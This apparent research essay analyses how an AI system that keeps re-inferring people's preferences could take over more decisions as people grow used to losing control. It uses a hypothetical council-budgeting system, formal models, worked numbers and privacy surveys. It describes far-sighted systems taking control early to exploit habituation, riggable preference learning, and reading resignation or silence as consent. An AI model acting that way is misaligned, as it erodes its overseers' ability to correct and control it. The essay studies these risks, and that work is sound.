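# Adaptive preferences, habituation and whether a learned aversion to lost control lasts

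## The argument and what it assumes

Many AI systems learn what people want from evidence such as choices, corrections and ratings, and then act on it. Such a system may learn that people dislike losing control, meaning the ability to make a decision themselves, or to overrule or take back one that a system makes. That gives the system a reason to leave decisions to people. But people's preferences often adjust to their circumstances, and they may object less to losing control once it has gone. The question is whether the system would then become less restrained too.

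In a hypothetical case, a town council hands its budgeting to an AI system. The system decides six of the ten spending categories, including roads, libraries and parks, and the councillors can read and comment on its decisions but cannot overrule them. The council keeps control of the other four, including the emergency reserve and new building, because the system estimates that the councillors would object strongly to losing those as well. In the first year, the councillors file complaints about the six categories they have lost, rate the arrangement poorly in the yearly review and ask for an override. Ten years later, the complaints have stopped, the ratings are good and nobody mentions an override. The system updates its estimate of what the councillors want and now has much less reason to leave the reserve under their control.

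The system's control share, the fraction of decisions it makes without people being able to overrule it, is 0.6 in this case. That number doesn't show the level at which people have lost control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that control exists at different levels, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it higher up. For example, a council that cannot move money from parks to libraries may still be able to cancel the contract. The councillors could stop caring about the parks budget with little consequence, but the consequences might be considerable if they stopped caring whether they could cancel the contract.

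### How a system learns what people prefer

Choices are one source of evidence. The system observes which options people take and works backwards to preferences under which those choices would make sense, a method that researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. Since people choose inconsistently, the system also needs a model of their errors. The most common one, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, is Boltzmann rationality, which makes the probability of choosing an option $a$ proportional to the exponential of its expected value to the person:

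$$P(a) \propto \exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(a)])$$

Here $U$ is how much the person values the option, and $\beta$ is how reliably they pick the better one. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, the probability that they choose the best option approaches 1. Suppose a councillor repeatedly chooses between two procedures for small purchases, identical except that one includes an override, and takes the override nine times in ten. With $\beta$ set to 1, the system infers that the override is worth $\ln 9$, or about 2.2 units, to her. If ten years later she takes it five times in ten, the inferred worth is zero. She may have stopped caring about the override, or she may have stopped reading the form and started ticking it at random, which would also give five in ten. A system that holds $\beta$ at 1 will infer in both cases that she is indifferent to the override.

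Corrections are more direct evidence. When a person stops the system or reverses something it did, the system can infer that the person preferred something else. Councillors who cannot overrule the system cannot correct it, so losing that power also removes one way the system could learn that they object to the loss.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a system's outputs, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. Further training then makes the system more likely to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

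A system uses evidence like this to build a model of what people value, and the model can include a dislike of the system's own power. If councillors complain more and give lower scores as they lose more decisions, then plans will score lower in the best-fitting model as the control share rises. The power penalty is the weight that share carries against a plan. If the penalty is high, the system leaves the emergency reserve to the council even where it could run the reserve somewhat better itself. If it is zero, the system considers only how well the reserve would be run. The system estimates this penalty from evidence rather than following a written rule, so new evidence can change it.

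Designers can choose how long a machine keeps gathering evidence about people's preferences. Re-inference means repeatedly estimating people's present preferences from fresh behaviour or feedback and acting on the newest estimate. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the best-known case for something like it in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that human behaviour should be the ultimate source of information about them. Russell's summary, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, says the main difference from older designs is that the machine keeps receiving information about preferences while it runs. The uncertainty is meant to improve safety, because a machine that may be wrong about what people want has some reason to let them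 switch it off. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, describes an earlier design of his own that goes further and relearns its models of human values periodically, perhaps at every time step.

Other designs learn a model of preferences once and then optimise it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that such a system can have an incentive to keep people as they were, which they call "reward lock-in". This contradicts a hope that makes these designs attractive, that a system serving people's initial wants will have no incentive to influence their later ones. In one of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a user, Charlie, at a time when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It may then go on encouraging those patterns, even if he was bound to question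 them later. A budgeting system with a penalty fixed in its first year would have a similar problem. It would keep declining the reserve even if the councillors had come, for good reasons, to want to hand it over.

### The four steps

An adaptive preference is one that has changed because the person's options changed, typically so that they value less what they can no longer have. Someone who moves from a house with a garden to a flat may decide after a few years that gardens are mostly work. Habituation is a weakening response to something a person meets repeatedly, without any new reason for the change, as when someone who lives beside a railway stops noticing the trains. That person may still prefer a quiet street. On the council, one member may come to think of budget-setting as drudgery that she is well rid of, while another stops bristling at the automatic reply to his comments, and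 in both cases the system receives fewer complaints.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. The system's restraint rests on people's objection to losing control.
2. That objection weakens after they have lost it.
3. The system re-infers people's current preferences and acts on the newest estimate.
4. So the system's restraint weakens.

The argument starts after some control has been lost through an outside cause, and it concerns what happens to the control that is left. Any objection can fade only after such a loss, and a system with a strong power penalty would not have taken the first six heads of spending on its own initiative. The council gave them away, perhaps because it was short of staff. Even then, weaker restraint leads to a larger control share only if something else favours one, such as a system that really does run the reserve more cheaply.

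The starting premise fails if the restraint does not depend on people's attitudes. A statute, for example, could reserve the emergency fund to elected members whatever they feel about it. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) proposes a technical counterpart, in which the system would score each action's effect on people's future options separately from its estimate of how people would judge the action. A change in their judgement would then not by itself remove the protection. More worryingly, the premise may also fail because the penalty never formed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the ratings behind current systems usually measure how good an output is by the standards for its kind, such as how well a reply follows instructions, and that models built on these ratings are unlikely to generalise beyond that context. A councillor's rating of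 a budget's quality, for example, does not show whether she would rather have drawn it up herself.

Whether people's objections weaken is an empirical question that no designer can settle by choice. Objections might persist, or even grow, since people sometimes value a freedom more when it is threatened, which psychologists call reactance. Even a real decline may be harmless if it reflects ten years of good budgets. However, the argument can work with a weaker second premise, because the system acts on evidence of objections and cannot observe them directly. A councillor who still minds but has stopped complaining leaves much the same record as one who no longer minds. Turnover also produces a similar record, because the average objection can fall without anyone changing their mind if half the seats have gone to people who never set a budget.

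The argument assumes that the system re-infers people's preferences from new evidence. That assumption fails if the system's estimate is fixed, or if the system treats new evidence more cautiously. For example, a system with a model of how people adapt could treat silence after a loss of control as weak evidence of consent. Aiming at what people would prefer if they were better informed, as some researchers have proposed, falls short here. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that preferences that adapt to circumstances, unlike those that change through learning, are no more informed than the ones they replace, so there may be no fact that would restore people's old objection if they learned it.

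Even if all these premises hold, the last step assumes that restraint varies with the strength of the objection. If a rule instead forbade the system to take over the reserve while the estimated objection exceeded some threshold, restraint would stay constant for years and then end abruptly when the estimate fell to that threshold.

### Why the argument needs no manipulation

Influence here means any difference a system makes to how people's preferences develop, compared with its doing nothing. Manipulation is influence that is meant to change people's preferences and bypasses their judgement. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) similarly distinguishes between preference change, permissible preference change and outright manipulation. The argument requires only that preferences change.

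Much of the worry about AI and preferences is that a system may have an incentive to change them. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, quote a passage from *Human Compatible* on recommendation algorithms that learn to modify the user's mind to get more reward. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the incentive with a numerical example. Their character Bob dislikes conspiracy content, so the system loses 100 points when it first shows him some. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system gains 100 points each time it shows him more. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, it does best by converting him whenever there are more than two steps.

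The budgeting system makes no such calculation and need not look ahead. Each year it works with the councillors as they are at the time. Living under an arrangement they cannot overrule changes the councillors, and this counts as influence whether or not any part of the system has that goal.

The difference matters for safeguards. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an AI adviser whose reward is people's approval and whose advice can make them more reliant on it. In its worked example, the adviser's best policy cultivates reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but not in sessions of fifteen. Keeping sessions short removes the incentive in that example, but it would not help the council, where no such incentive existed. Searching the system's messages for flattery or deceit would also find nothing. An observer would then be in the position Ashton and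 Franklin describe, unable to know whether the system is doing a really good job or has altered its users' preferences until they think so.

Small influences may be enough to change people's goals. Mitelut and colleagues simulated people who take recommendations from truthful, non-coercive systems. The systems could change people's goals drastically even when their influence was ten to a hundred times smaller than the other influences on them. The simulations are simple, and they assume that a recommendation changes how much a person values the option. They are evidence that a small influence can compound, but they don't show whether recommendations influence real people in this way.

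### Who has argued which part

Russell calls the plasticity of human preferences an open problem for his own proposal. He asks how to decide on behalf of someone whose preferences change, and how to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. Hibbard notes two relevant warnings in *Human Compatible*, one against using AI to engineer people's preferences and one against relying on AI so heavily that people become enfeebled. The four-step argument connects these concerns, because growing used to dependence is a change of preference that nobody has to engineer.

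Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask how an AI system should assist a person whose preferences have adapted to oppressive or addictive surroundings, a problem they take from the philosophers Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. They warn that optimising for the person's current preferences risks shifting those preferences in undesirable ways. They ask about surroundings that existed before the assistant arrived, but on the council the assistant itself is the surroundings. Its power has therefore helped to form the preferences it consults about that power.

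Mitelut and colleagues come closest to the whole argument. They hold that people may not notice a loss of agency and so will not penalise it when they evaluate a system. A system that follows those evaluations can then erode their agency further without seeking power or coercing anyone. A shorter version of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* blames research that concentrates on representing human values accurately and ignores how they change. But the mechanism Mitelut and colleagues describe depends on people being unaware of the loss, and the councillors noticed it, objected to it and later stopped objecting. Telling people what they have lost might cure unawareness but would probably do little to keep their objections from fading.

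Two papers from 2026 address the feedback more directly. *Constructive Alignment* criticises the habit of treating preferences as fixed targets and proposes regulating how AI systems influence the way preferences develop. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* describes an AI delegate that serves a person's stated objective while making the person less able to revise it. It argues that being able to refuse or exit matters as well as getting what one appears to want.

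Oberman describes the related problem most precisely. In his example, a driver asks an assistant for directions, finds that it is usually right and stops checking. A year later she cannot work out the route alone. Her goals have not changed, but she has lost the habit of overruling the assistant. Oberman leaves changes in what people want to future work. In practice, lost habits and changed preferences may be hard to distinguish, because a system that estimates preferences from how often people overrule it would treat the driver's lost habit as a change in what she wants.

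## How re-inference turns a weaker objection into more AI control

Most formal models of AI decision-making assume that people's preferences stay the same. The usual one, a Markov decision process, consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a fixed reward function that scores every step. It cannot describe councillors who mind less each year, because the same decision would need one score in the first year and another in the tenth.

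### A model with changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues extend the model to cover cases like this. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of world states and $A$ the set of actions, as before. $\Theta$ is the set of conditions the person can be in, and each condition $\theta$ determines how she evaluates what happens. The rule $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the joint probability of the next world state and the person's next condition, so an action can change either or both. $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the score a person in condition $\theta$ gives a single step.

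In the council's case, $s$ records which spending categories the system controls, $a$ is the system's decision to take or return some of them, and $\theta$ is how strongly the councillors mind losing control. The same takeover of the emergency reserve might score −50 under the first year's $\theta$ and −2 under the tenth year's.

Carroll and colleagues use $\theta$ to cover preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects a person's evaluations, because present learning methods cannot separate these. They treat a person's reward function as whatever the best available method would learn from her at that moment. A re-inferring system also works with this learned function.

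The model doesn't determine which $\theta$ should judge a decision when several disagree, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible answers. A re-inferring system uses the current $\theta$ for each new decision. Once the councillors have changed, their first-year evaluation no longer affects what the system does.

### When a change counts as influence

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a policy of doing nothing, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. Under that policy people's preferences may still change, as they age or talk to each other, and the probabilities of the various paths they could take make up the "natural reward evolution". A policy $\pi$ influences people if it leads to different probabilities over $H$ steps:

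$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

This condition does not mention aims or methods, so if the councillors' objection fades because the system runs six categories, that counts as influence even though nobody manipulated them. The condition also covers welcome changes, such as councillors coming to trust the system after ten years of good budgets.

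Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences people. This is broader than the ordinary meaning of "incentive" because it includes accidental side effects. Their example is a system that scores well only by acting as randomly as possible. If its random behaviour happens to change people's preferences, that counts, even though the system gains nothing from the change. Narrower definitions exclude such cases on the assumption that accidental influence is usually less harmful, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that this holds in many real settings.

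The definition depends on what "doing nothing" means, so we can't say whether a system caused an objection to fade until we specify the alternative. Without the budgeting system, the councillors might have set the budgets themselves, or they might have hired an accountancy firm that they could not overrule, in which case they would have got used to the loss anyway. Research on social media has the same difficulty. Carroll and colleagues note that studies have compared recommendation algorithms with a chronological feed, random recommendations and no platform at all.

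### A worked example

The following example is an illustration. Its numbers make the arithmetic easy and do not come from data.

Once per period, a system chooses its control share $c$, between 0 and 1. Control brings a benefit of $2c$, because the system does the work somewhat better than people would. The power penalty $\lambda$ counts against it, and the system maximises

$$2c - \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda c^2$$

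The squared term means that people hardly mind losing the first few decisions and mind each further one more. The system gains from taking more control until the extra penalty, $\lambda c$, equals the extra benefit, 2. It therefore chooses $c = 2/\lambda$, or full control once $\lambda$ is 2 or less. If $\lambda$ starts at 10, the system takes a share of 0.20.

People then habituate, and they do so faster the more control the system has. Each period multiplies the penalty by $1 - 0.5c$, after which the system re-infers it and chooses again:

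$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t(1 - 0.5c_t) = \lambda_t - 0.5\lambda_t c_t = \lambda_t - 1$$

The last step holds because the system always chooses $c$ so that $\lambda c = 2$. As people mind losing control less, the system takes just enough extra control to keep the penalty falling by 1 per period.

The control share rises slowly at first and then quickly: 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.29, 0.33, 0.40, 0.50, 0.67, 1.00. It rises by 0.02 when the penalty falls from 10 to 9, but by 0.33 when the penalty falls from 3 to 2. Extending a straight line through the first three periods gives a share of 0.40 in the ninth, when the system has full control.

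If the system did nothing, $c$ would be 0 in every period and the penalty would stay at 10. The decline in the penalty therefore counts as the system's influence, even though the system never aims for it.

Continued re-inference doesn't correct the outcome. Once the system has full control, the penalty halves every period, so each new estimate gives the system less reason to return any of it. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that periodically retraining a system that locks people into particular preferences may not help, because people may express a preference for staying as they are.

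### When recovery is fast enough

People may also regain some of their objection, for instance when a bad decision reminds them what they gave up. Suppose that each period restores a fraction $r$ of the penalty lost so far:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t - 1 + r(10 - \lambda_t)$$

The penalty stops falling when recovery balances habituation, at $\lambda = 10 - 1/r$. With $r = 0.25$, the penalty settles at 6 and the system's share at 1/3. The system takes full control once the penalty falls to 2, so recovery prevents full control only if $10 - 1/r > 2$, which means $r > 0.125$. If $r$ is lower than that, recovery only delays full control.

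| Period | Share, no recovery | Share, r = 0.1 | Share, r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The three cases look almost the same for the first four periods. They must be identical in the second, because people start with their objection intact and so have none to recover. With four years of noisy real data, an observer probably couldn't tell a system that will stop at a third of the control from one that will end up with all of it.

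The restraint can fail even if people still object to the system having full control. With $r = 0.1$, the penalty for full control settles at about 1.7, too low to outweigh a benefit of 2.

### Which assumptions matter most

Write $b$ for the benefit of control, $h$ for the rate of habituation and $\lambda_0$ for the starting penalty. Recovery prevents full control only if

$$r > \frac{hb}{\lambda_0 - b}$$

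With $b = 2$, $h = 0.5$ and $\lambda_0 = 10$, this gives a threshold of 0.125. A higher benefit raises the threshold because the system takes more control, which speeds up habituation, and because a higher penalty is needed to hold the system back. If the benefit doubles to 4, the threshold rises to 0.33. People who recover at a rate of 0.25 would hold the less useful system to a third of decisions, but the more useful one would end up with all of them. The restraint could therefore fail after many stable years because the system became more capable, even if people adapted no faster.

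The squared penalty also matters, because it is almost zero for the first small share of control, so the system starts the process by itself. If the penalty were instead proportional to the share, the system would maximise $2c - \lambda c$ and take nothing at a penalty of 10. People would have nothing to get used to, and the restraint would last unless an outside cause started the process, as it did on the council. If a contract gave the system 0.6 of the decisions, for example, the penalty would fall by 30 per cent a year, from 10 to 7, 4.9, 3.4, 2.4 and 1.7. For five years the system would have no reason to take more than its contract gave it. In the sixth, with the penalty below 2, it would have reason to take the remaining four categories all at once.

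Objections may also fail to recover to their original level. The formula assumes that the penalty always moves back towards 10, which seems plausible only while enough people remember having control. If newcomers who never had it gradually replace them, the level to which objections recover may fall too. With $r = 0.25$, the system ends at full control once that level has dropped to 6.

Some of the objection might never fade, which a single number for $\lambda$ doesn't show. *Constructive Alignment* distinguishes short-term wants from practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values, and describes abstract values as relatively persistent. A councillor's annoyance at losing the parks budget might be a want, while her belief that elected people should govern is a value. If that value kept the penalty from falling below 5, the control share could never exceed 0.40, however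 slowly people recovered.

The process reverses if losing control makes people value it more. Replacing $1 - 0.5c$ with $1 + 0.5c$ makes the penalty rise by 1 per period, so the share shrinks from 0.20 to 0.18 and then 0.17.

The estimated penalty can also fall from 10, and the control share can rise, along the same paths if people merely stop complaining.

### A system that foresees the fading

The system in the example is short-sighted, since it ignores how this period's choice affects later penalties. A far-sighted system might instead maximise its total score over many periods, where people's feelings at the time determine each period's score. This objective, which Carroll and colleagues call "real-time reward", gives the system a reason to take control early, because people who have got used to losing control will penalise it less later.

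In the example without recovery, planning far ahead makes a large difference. A system that plans over a very long run takes a share of about 0.66 in the first period, 0.80 in the second and almost everything from the third on. People mind this a great deal at first, so after three periods its total score is −1.4, compared with 0.7 for the short-sighted system. After nine periods its total is 8.6, compared with 3.9. A system that looks only two periods ahead gains much less from foresight, and its first share is 0.21 instead of 0.20.

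Recovery also offers less protection against a far-sighted system. With $r = 0.25$, the short-sighted system stops at 0.33, but the constant share with the highest long-run score is about 0.62. At that share the penalty settles at about 4.5, and a system that responded only to people's present preferences would reduce its share to 0.45. The far-sighted system keeps the extra control because returning it would let people's objections recover. An overseer could look for this difference, since a short-sighted system with accurate estimates never takes more control than people's present preferences support, whereas a far-sighted one may do so for years.

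Carroll and colleagues describe a smaller case of the same kind, in a cooking game where a robot and a human player make soup together. At first, the player enjoys only delivering finished soups. In their model, doing a task makes the player like it more, and each onion the player puts in a pot moves the preference halfway towards liking onions. Every soup needs three onions but only one delivery, so a player who enjoys handling onions has more to enjoy. A robot that maximises real-time reward would therefore have an incentive to block the plates until the player gives up and carries onions. This is a thought experiment, not a result from a trained robot, but it shows how taking away an option can make someone stop wanting it.

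Their Theorem 1 gives a general condition for such an incentive. Suppose people can be in only two states, original and changed. Suppose also that the average reward per step available after the change, as the changed people judge it, is higher by some fixed margin than the best average available without the change, as the original people judge it. Then, if the system plans far enough ahead, every policy that maximises real-time reward changes people.

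The theorem requires a finite model in which the outcome of every action is certain. The change must be irreversible and must happen only when the system takes a particular action in a situation it can reach. In the proof, making the change causes a fixed loss, while the gain from it grows with every later step, so over a long enough period the gain must outweigh the loss, however large the loss is.

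A reduced version of the worked example meets these conditions. Suppose the system chooses from a short list of possible shares, the penalty is either 10 or 1, and one period of full control permanently lowers people's penalty from 10 to 1. A system that never takes full control scores at most 0.2 per period. One that does scores −3 in that period and 1.5 in every later one, so its total is higher over four or more periods.

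The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so an incentive can exist even when that condition isn't met. Recovery breaks the requirement that the change be irreversible, but the far-sighted system in the example still gained from holding more control. The theorem also concerns the best possible policy, which training may not find. More fundamentally, real-time reward adds the scores of the original people to those of the changed people as if they shared a scale. Carroll and colleagues point out that philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons make sense. If they don't, the later gains cannot offset the −3, and the objective itself is flawed.

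Making systems short-sighted would remove the incentive to take control early, but the first version of the example shows that it would not stop the gradual process. It may also be hard to establish that a system is short-sighted. Carroll and colleagues discuss recommendation systems that choose one item at a time by predicting a long-term measure, such as how long a user will keep watching in a session. They prove that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeatedly deploying and retraining such a system can lead it to the same policy as explicit long-term planning. They add that real systems are messier and that nobody has yet studied how much this weakens the effect. The same could happen to a budgeting system that each year chose the plan with the best predicted five-year satisfaction. Its data would come to show that councillors are more satisfied some years after a large handover,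 so it would favour large handovers without explicitly representing habituation.

### Learning a fixed preference and tracking a changing one

A falling estimate can mean that people have changed or that the system has learned something about them. Probability theory offers a partial way to distinguish these. Suppose a system assigns equal probability to the penalty being fixed at 10 or at 4, so its estimate is 7. In its model, the probability of a complaint is 0.8 if the penalty is 10 and 0.2 if it is 4. A complaint raises the estimate to 8.8, and the absence of one lowers it to 5.2. The two outcomes are equally likely under the model, so the average of the possible new estimates is again 7.

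The same holds for any system that learns about a fixed quantity by Bayes' rule. If $\hat{\lambda}_t$ is its estimate after the evidence up to time $t$, then

$$E[\hat{\lambda}_{t+1} \mid \text{evidence up to } t] = \hat{\lambda}_t$$

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. The system can expect its estimate of the penalty to change, but not to fall on average, because then it would already have reason to lower the estimate now. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version for systems that learn a reward function while acting on it. If the reward function depends only on facts outside the system's control, the system's expected estimate of that function is a martingale whatever the system does.

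This limits how far a system can expect its own restraint to weaken. Suppose its estimate of the penalty is 10 and it is certain the true penalty is at most 12. Then it can give the estimate at most a one in five chance of ever falling to 2, because otherwise its possible future estimates could not average 10. In the worked example, however, the fall to 2 is certain from the start.

So if a decline is predictable, either the preference is changing or the inference is biased. The system may be misreading the evidence, for example by treating silence as consent, or its starting estimate may have been too high. A single fall proves neither, because unexpected evidence will sometimes lower an unbiased estimate. A fall suggests one or the other if someone could have forecast it from the evidence the system already had. For example, if the estimate started at the same value for fifty councils and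 then dropped by about 1 a year for nearly all of them, unexpected evidence would be a poor explanation.

Armstrong and colleagues also show what can go wrong when the system's own actions affect what it learns. In their main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal to achieve. If both parents would give the same answer, asking either one reveals a fact. But if the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child in effect chooses the goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" when the system's policy can shift the expected result like this.

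In the worked example, next period's penalty is 10 if the system takes no control now and 5 if it takes all of it. A system that treated people's later answer as what they had wanted all along could get a more convenient answer by taking more control before it asked.

An agent can also manipulate an estimate that has no drift. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that will play white or black in a chess game, depending on a coin toss, and wants its side to win. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse its goal. The two possible goals, a white win and a black win, each still have a probability of one half, so the expected estimate does not change. But the agent will then try to lose, which is much easier than winning.

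A system can also model the penalty as something that changes over time, which lets it correctly predict a decline. The martingale property still applies to its estimate of the penalty at any particular date. For example, its estimate of how much the councillors minded in the first year should not fall predictably just because they are calm in the tenth. If that estimate drops steadily as complaints stop, the system is probably treating a change in the councillors as evidence that they never minded much. Carroll and colleagues note a gap in the literature on how to separate changes in a reward function from changes in beliefs about it.

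The mistaken assumption that preferences are fixed can slow people's loss of control. In the worked example without recovery, suppose the system measures the penalty accurately each period but assumes it never changes. It would give all its measurements equal weight and act on their average. In the ninth period, people's actual penalty has fallen to 3.6, but the average is still 6.5, so the system's share is 0.31. The system that tracks the change accurately has full control by then. As low measurements accumulate, the average falls, and the system with the mistaken assumption takes full control in period 37.

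## Why an objection disappears, and how to find out

The record of complaints rarely shows why the estimated power penalty has fallen. Councillors who have stopped complaining may have stopped noticing the arrangement, or talked themselves into liking it. They may have good grounds for trusting the system, or have concluded that complaints achieve nothing. After ten years, they may also be unable to tell a good parks budget from a poor one.

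### Five reasons people stop objecting

Habituation weakens a person's reaction, often without changing her opinion. A councillor who has got used to the automatic replies complains less about everything, whether the system has done well or badly, and has no particular reason to give if asked why. Her objection can return when the routine changes, much as someone who lives beside a railway notices the trains again after a fortnight away. A cut to the library she uses might be enough to bring it back.

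Rationalisation, which psychologists have also studied in the laboratory, changes the opinion itself. The councillor comes to see budget-setting as tedious because the arrangement seems settled and is easier to live with if she approves of it. She gives high ratings and can defend them, so a system that reads her comments will find sincere arguments for its own control. The timing is a clue, since she warms to the arrangement when the loss becomes final, not when she learns more about the budgets. Reopening the decision should weaken her motive to approve, although by then she may believe her own arguments.

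Someone with justified trust has learned something about the system, and may value control as much as before but expect to need it less. Her objections become selective. She accepts the parks budget, which the system has handled well for years, but still queries its first budget for a new swimming pool. Her objection returns if she sees evidence of failure. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on data rights, reports that people who trust a company highly feel less need to read its privacy policy. Trust that was justified in the fifth year can therefore continue after the budgets get worse, because nobody is checking them.

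A councillor who has become resigned still minds but has concluded that objecting is useless or not worth it. She stops filing complaints, though she may still grumble to colleagues where the system doesn't record it. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) describes people who see the spread of AI in medicine as unavoidable and out of their hands, which makes its risks seem less urgent. One called it "inevitable as we progress as a civilization". That remark also fits rationalisation, since it presents the inevitable as progress, so even a person's own explanation may not show whether she is resigned or rationalising. A resigned person should start objecting again if she sees that objecting works.

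An objection can also disappear because people lose the skill or memory they need to compare options. Oberman's driver, for example, can no longer work out a route without her assistant. Similarly, a councillor needs some idea of a better budget to object to the one proposed, but it may be ten years since anyone on the council drew up a parks budget, and newer members never have. They approve what they receive, or answer "don't know", and judge the system by its own reports. Returning the decision to them would not bring back the objection until they had practised budgeting, or until someone had compared the system's budgets with the old ones for them.

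### People who still mind but do nothing

Privacy research is useful evidence on resignation because internet users have lost much of their control over personal data and researchers have questioned them about it for years. Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, define digital resignation as wanting to control what companies know about you but feeling unable to. They consider it a rational response to surveillance and argue that companies' routine practices encourage it.

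Turow, Hennessy and Draper, in *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, measured resignation in a 2015 telephone survey of 1,506 American internet users. They counted people as resigned if they agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online and that they had come to accept having little. Of the respondents, 84 per cent agreed with the first statement, 65 per cent with the second and 58 per cent with both. In the same survey, 43 per cent said they would let their supermarket record their purchases in return for discounts. Of those who accepted, 57 per cent were resigned and only 32 per cent thought such exchanges fair, even on a generous measure, although marketers tend to read acceptance as approval.

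Resignation did not necessarily make people accept the deal. The proportion of resigned people was almost the same among those who accepted as in the whole sample, and Turow and colleagues found no statistical relationship between resignation and acceptance. However, a system with data only on acceptances could not have distinguished the people who approved from those who had given up.

*Americans Can't Consent* (2023) reports a follow-up survey of 2,014 people in 2022, which classed 74 per cent as resigned. Turow sees this as a large increase, according to Reissman in *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data*. Some of it may come from the change of method, since nearly all the later respondents answered online. More importantly for the argument about adaptation, people became more convinced that they had little control without, apparently, coming to want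 it less. In 2022, 91 per cent wanted control, and the proportion who strongly agreed was 60 per cent, compared with 61 per cent in 2015. Acceptance of the supermarket deal rose from 43 to 47 per cent, which a system learning from choices might have taken for a slight softening. The statement about wanting control is easy to agree with, though, so the survey could have missed a fall in how much people would give up for control.

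These surveys questioned different people each time, but Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Neglect to Resignation*, followed 31 smartphone users in China, interviewing them in 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2023. Of the 25 who completed all four interviews, 20 went through the same three stages. At first they gave apps access to their contacts, photos and location because the functions seemed to need it. Then they noticed ads that matched their searches, and many tightened their settings or cleared their histories. By 2023, most had given up trying to protect their data. A system that learned only from whether people protected their data would have recorded tolerance, then objection, then tolerance again, even though people were more worried in the last interviews than in the first.

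Some participants gave up their precautions because they saw no effect. One had typed questions to an AI assistant instead of speaking them, then decided that sending one fewer voice message made no difference. Others found the precautions exhausting. Three people kept going. Two of them relied on their own knowledge of the technology, and the third had suffered identity theft, in which someone used their details to take out a mortgage. Another participant, who took only a few precautions by 2023, said they had more or less stopped worrying about privacy. Resignation may therefore develop into a real change in what people mind. If so, there would be less of the objection left to revive later.

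The sample is small and came partly from the researchers' own networks. The proportion of 20 in 25 also may not hold outside China, where a few apps combine messaging, payment and identity, which makes them unusually hard to leave. Meng and colleagues strengthened the study by recording people's views at the time instead of relying on their later memories.

People fail to use their rights for other reasons too. *SoK* lists trust, indifference and the burden of exercising those rights. *Towards democratic data agency* (2025) finds that few people have the knowledge, skills and energy to understand and act on what happens to their data.

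### How a system misreads silence

A simple model shows how resignation affects the estimated penalty. Suppose a councillor objects to a decision with probability

$$P(\text{object}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\lambda p - 2)}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is how strongly she minds losing control, $p$ is her estimate of the chance that objecting works, and 2 is the trouble objecting takes. This is the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$ for choosing between objecting, which is worth $\lambda p - 2$ to her, and keeping quiet, which is worth 0.

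With $\lambda = 10$ and $p = 0.3$, she objects 73 per cent of the time. After some years of automatic replies, she puts $p$ at 0.1 and objects 27 per cent of the time, though she minds just as much. A system that still assumes $p = 0.3$ solves $0.3\lambda - 2 = -1$ to find the penalty that fits the new rate, and infers that $\lambda$ is about 3.3. If it chooses a control share of $2/\lambda$, as in the earlier worked example, it would then raise its share from 0.20 to 0.60.

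More data of the same kind would not correct the mistake, because the frequency of objections depends on $\lambda$ and $p$ only through their product. The model predicts the same 27 per cent for a penalty of 10 with a 0.1 chance of success as for a penalty of 5 with a 0.2 chance. If she thought objecting hopeless, she would object 12 per cent of the time however much she minded, the same as someone who didn't mind at all. Extra trouble also makes objections less frequent. If a longer form raised the trouble of objecting from 2 to 4 while $p$ stayed at 0.3, she would again object 27 per cent of the time.

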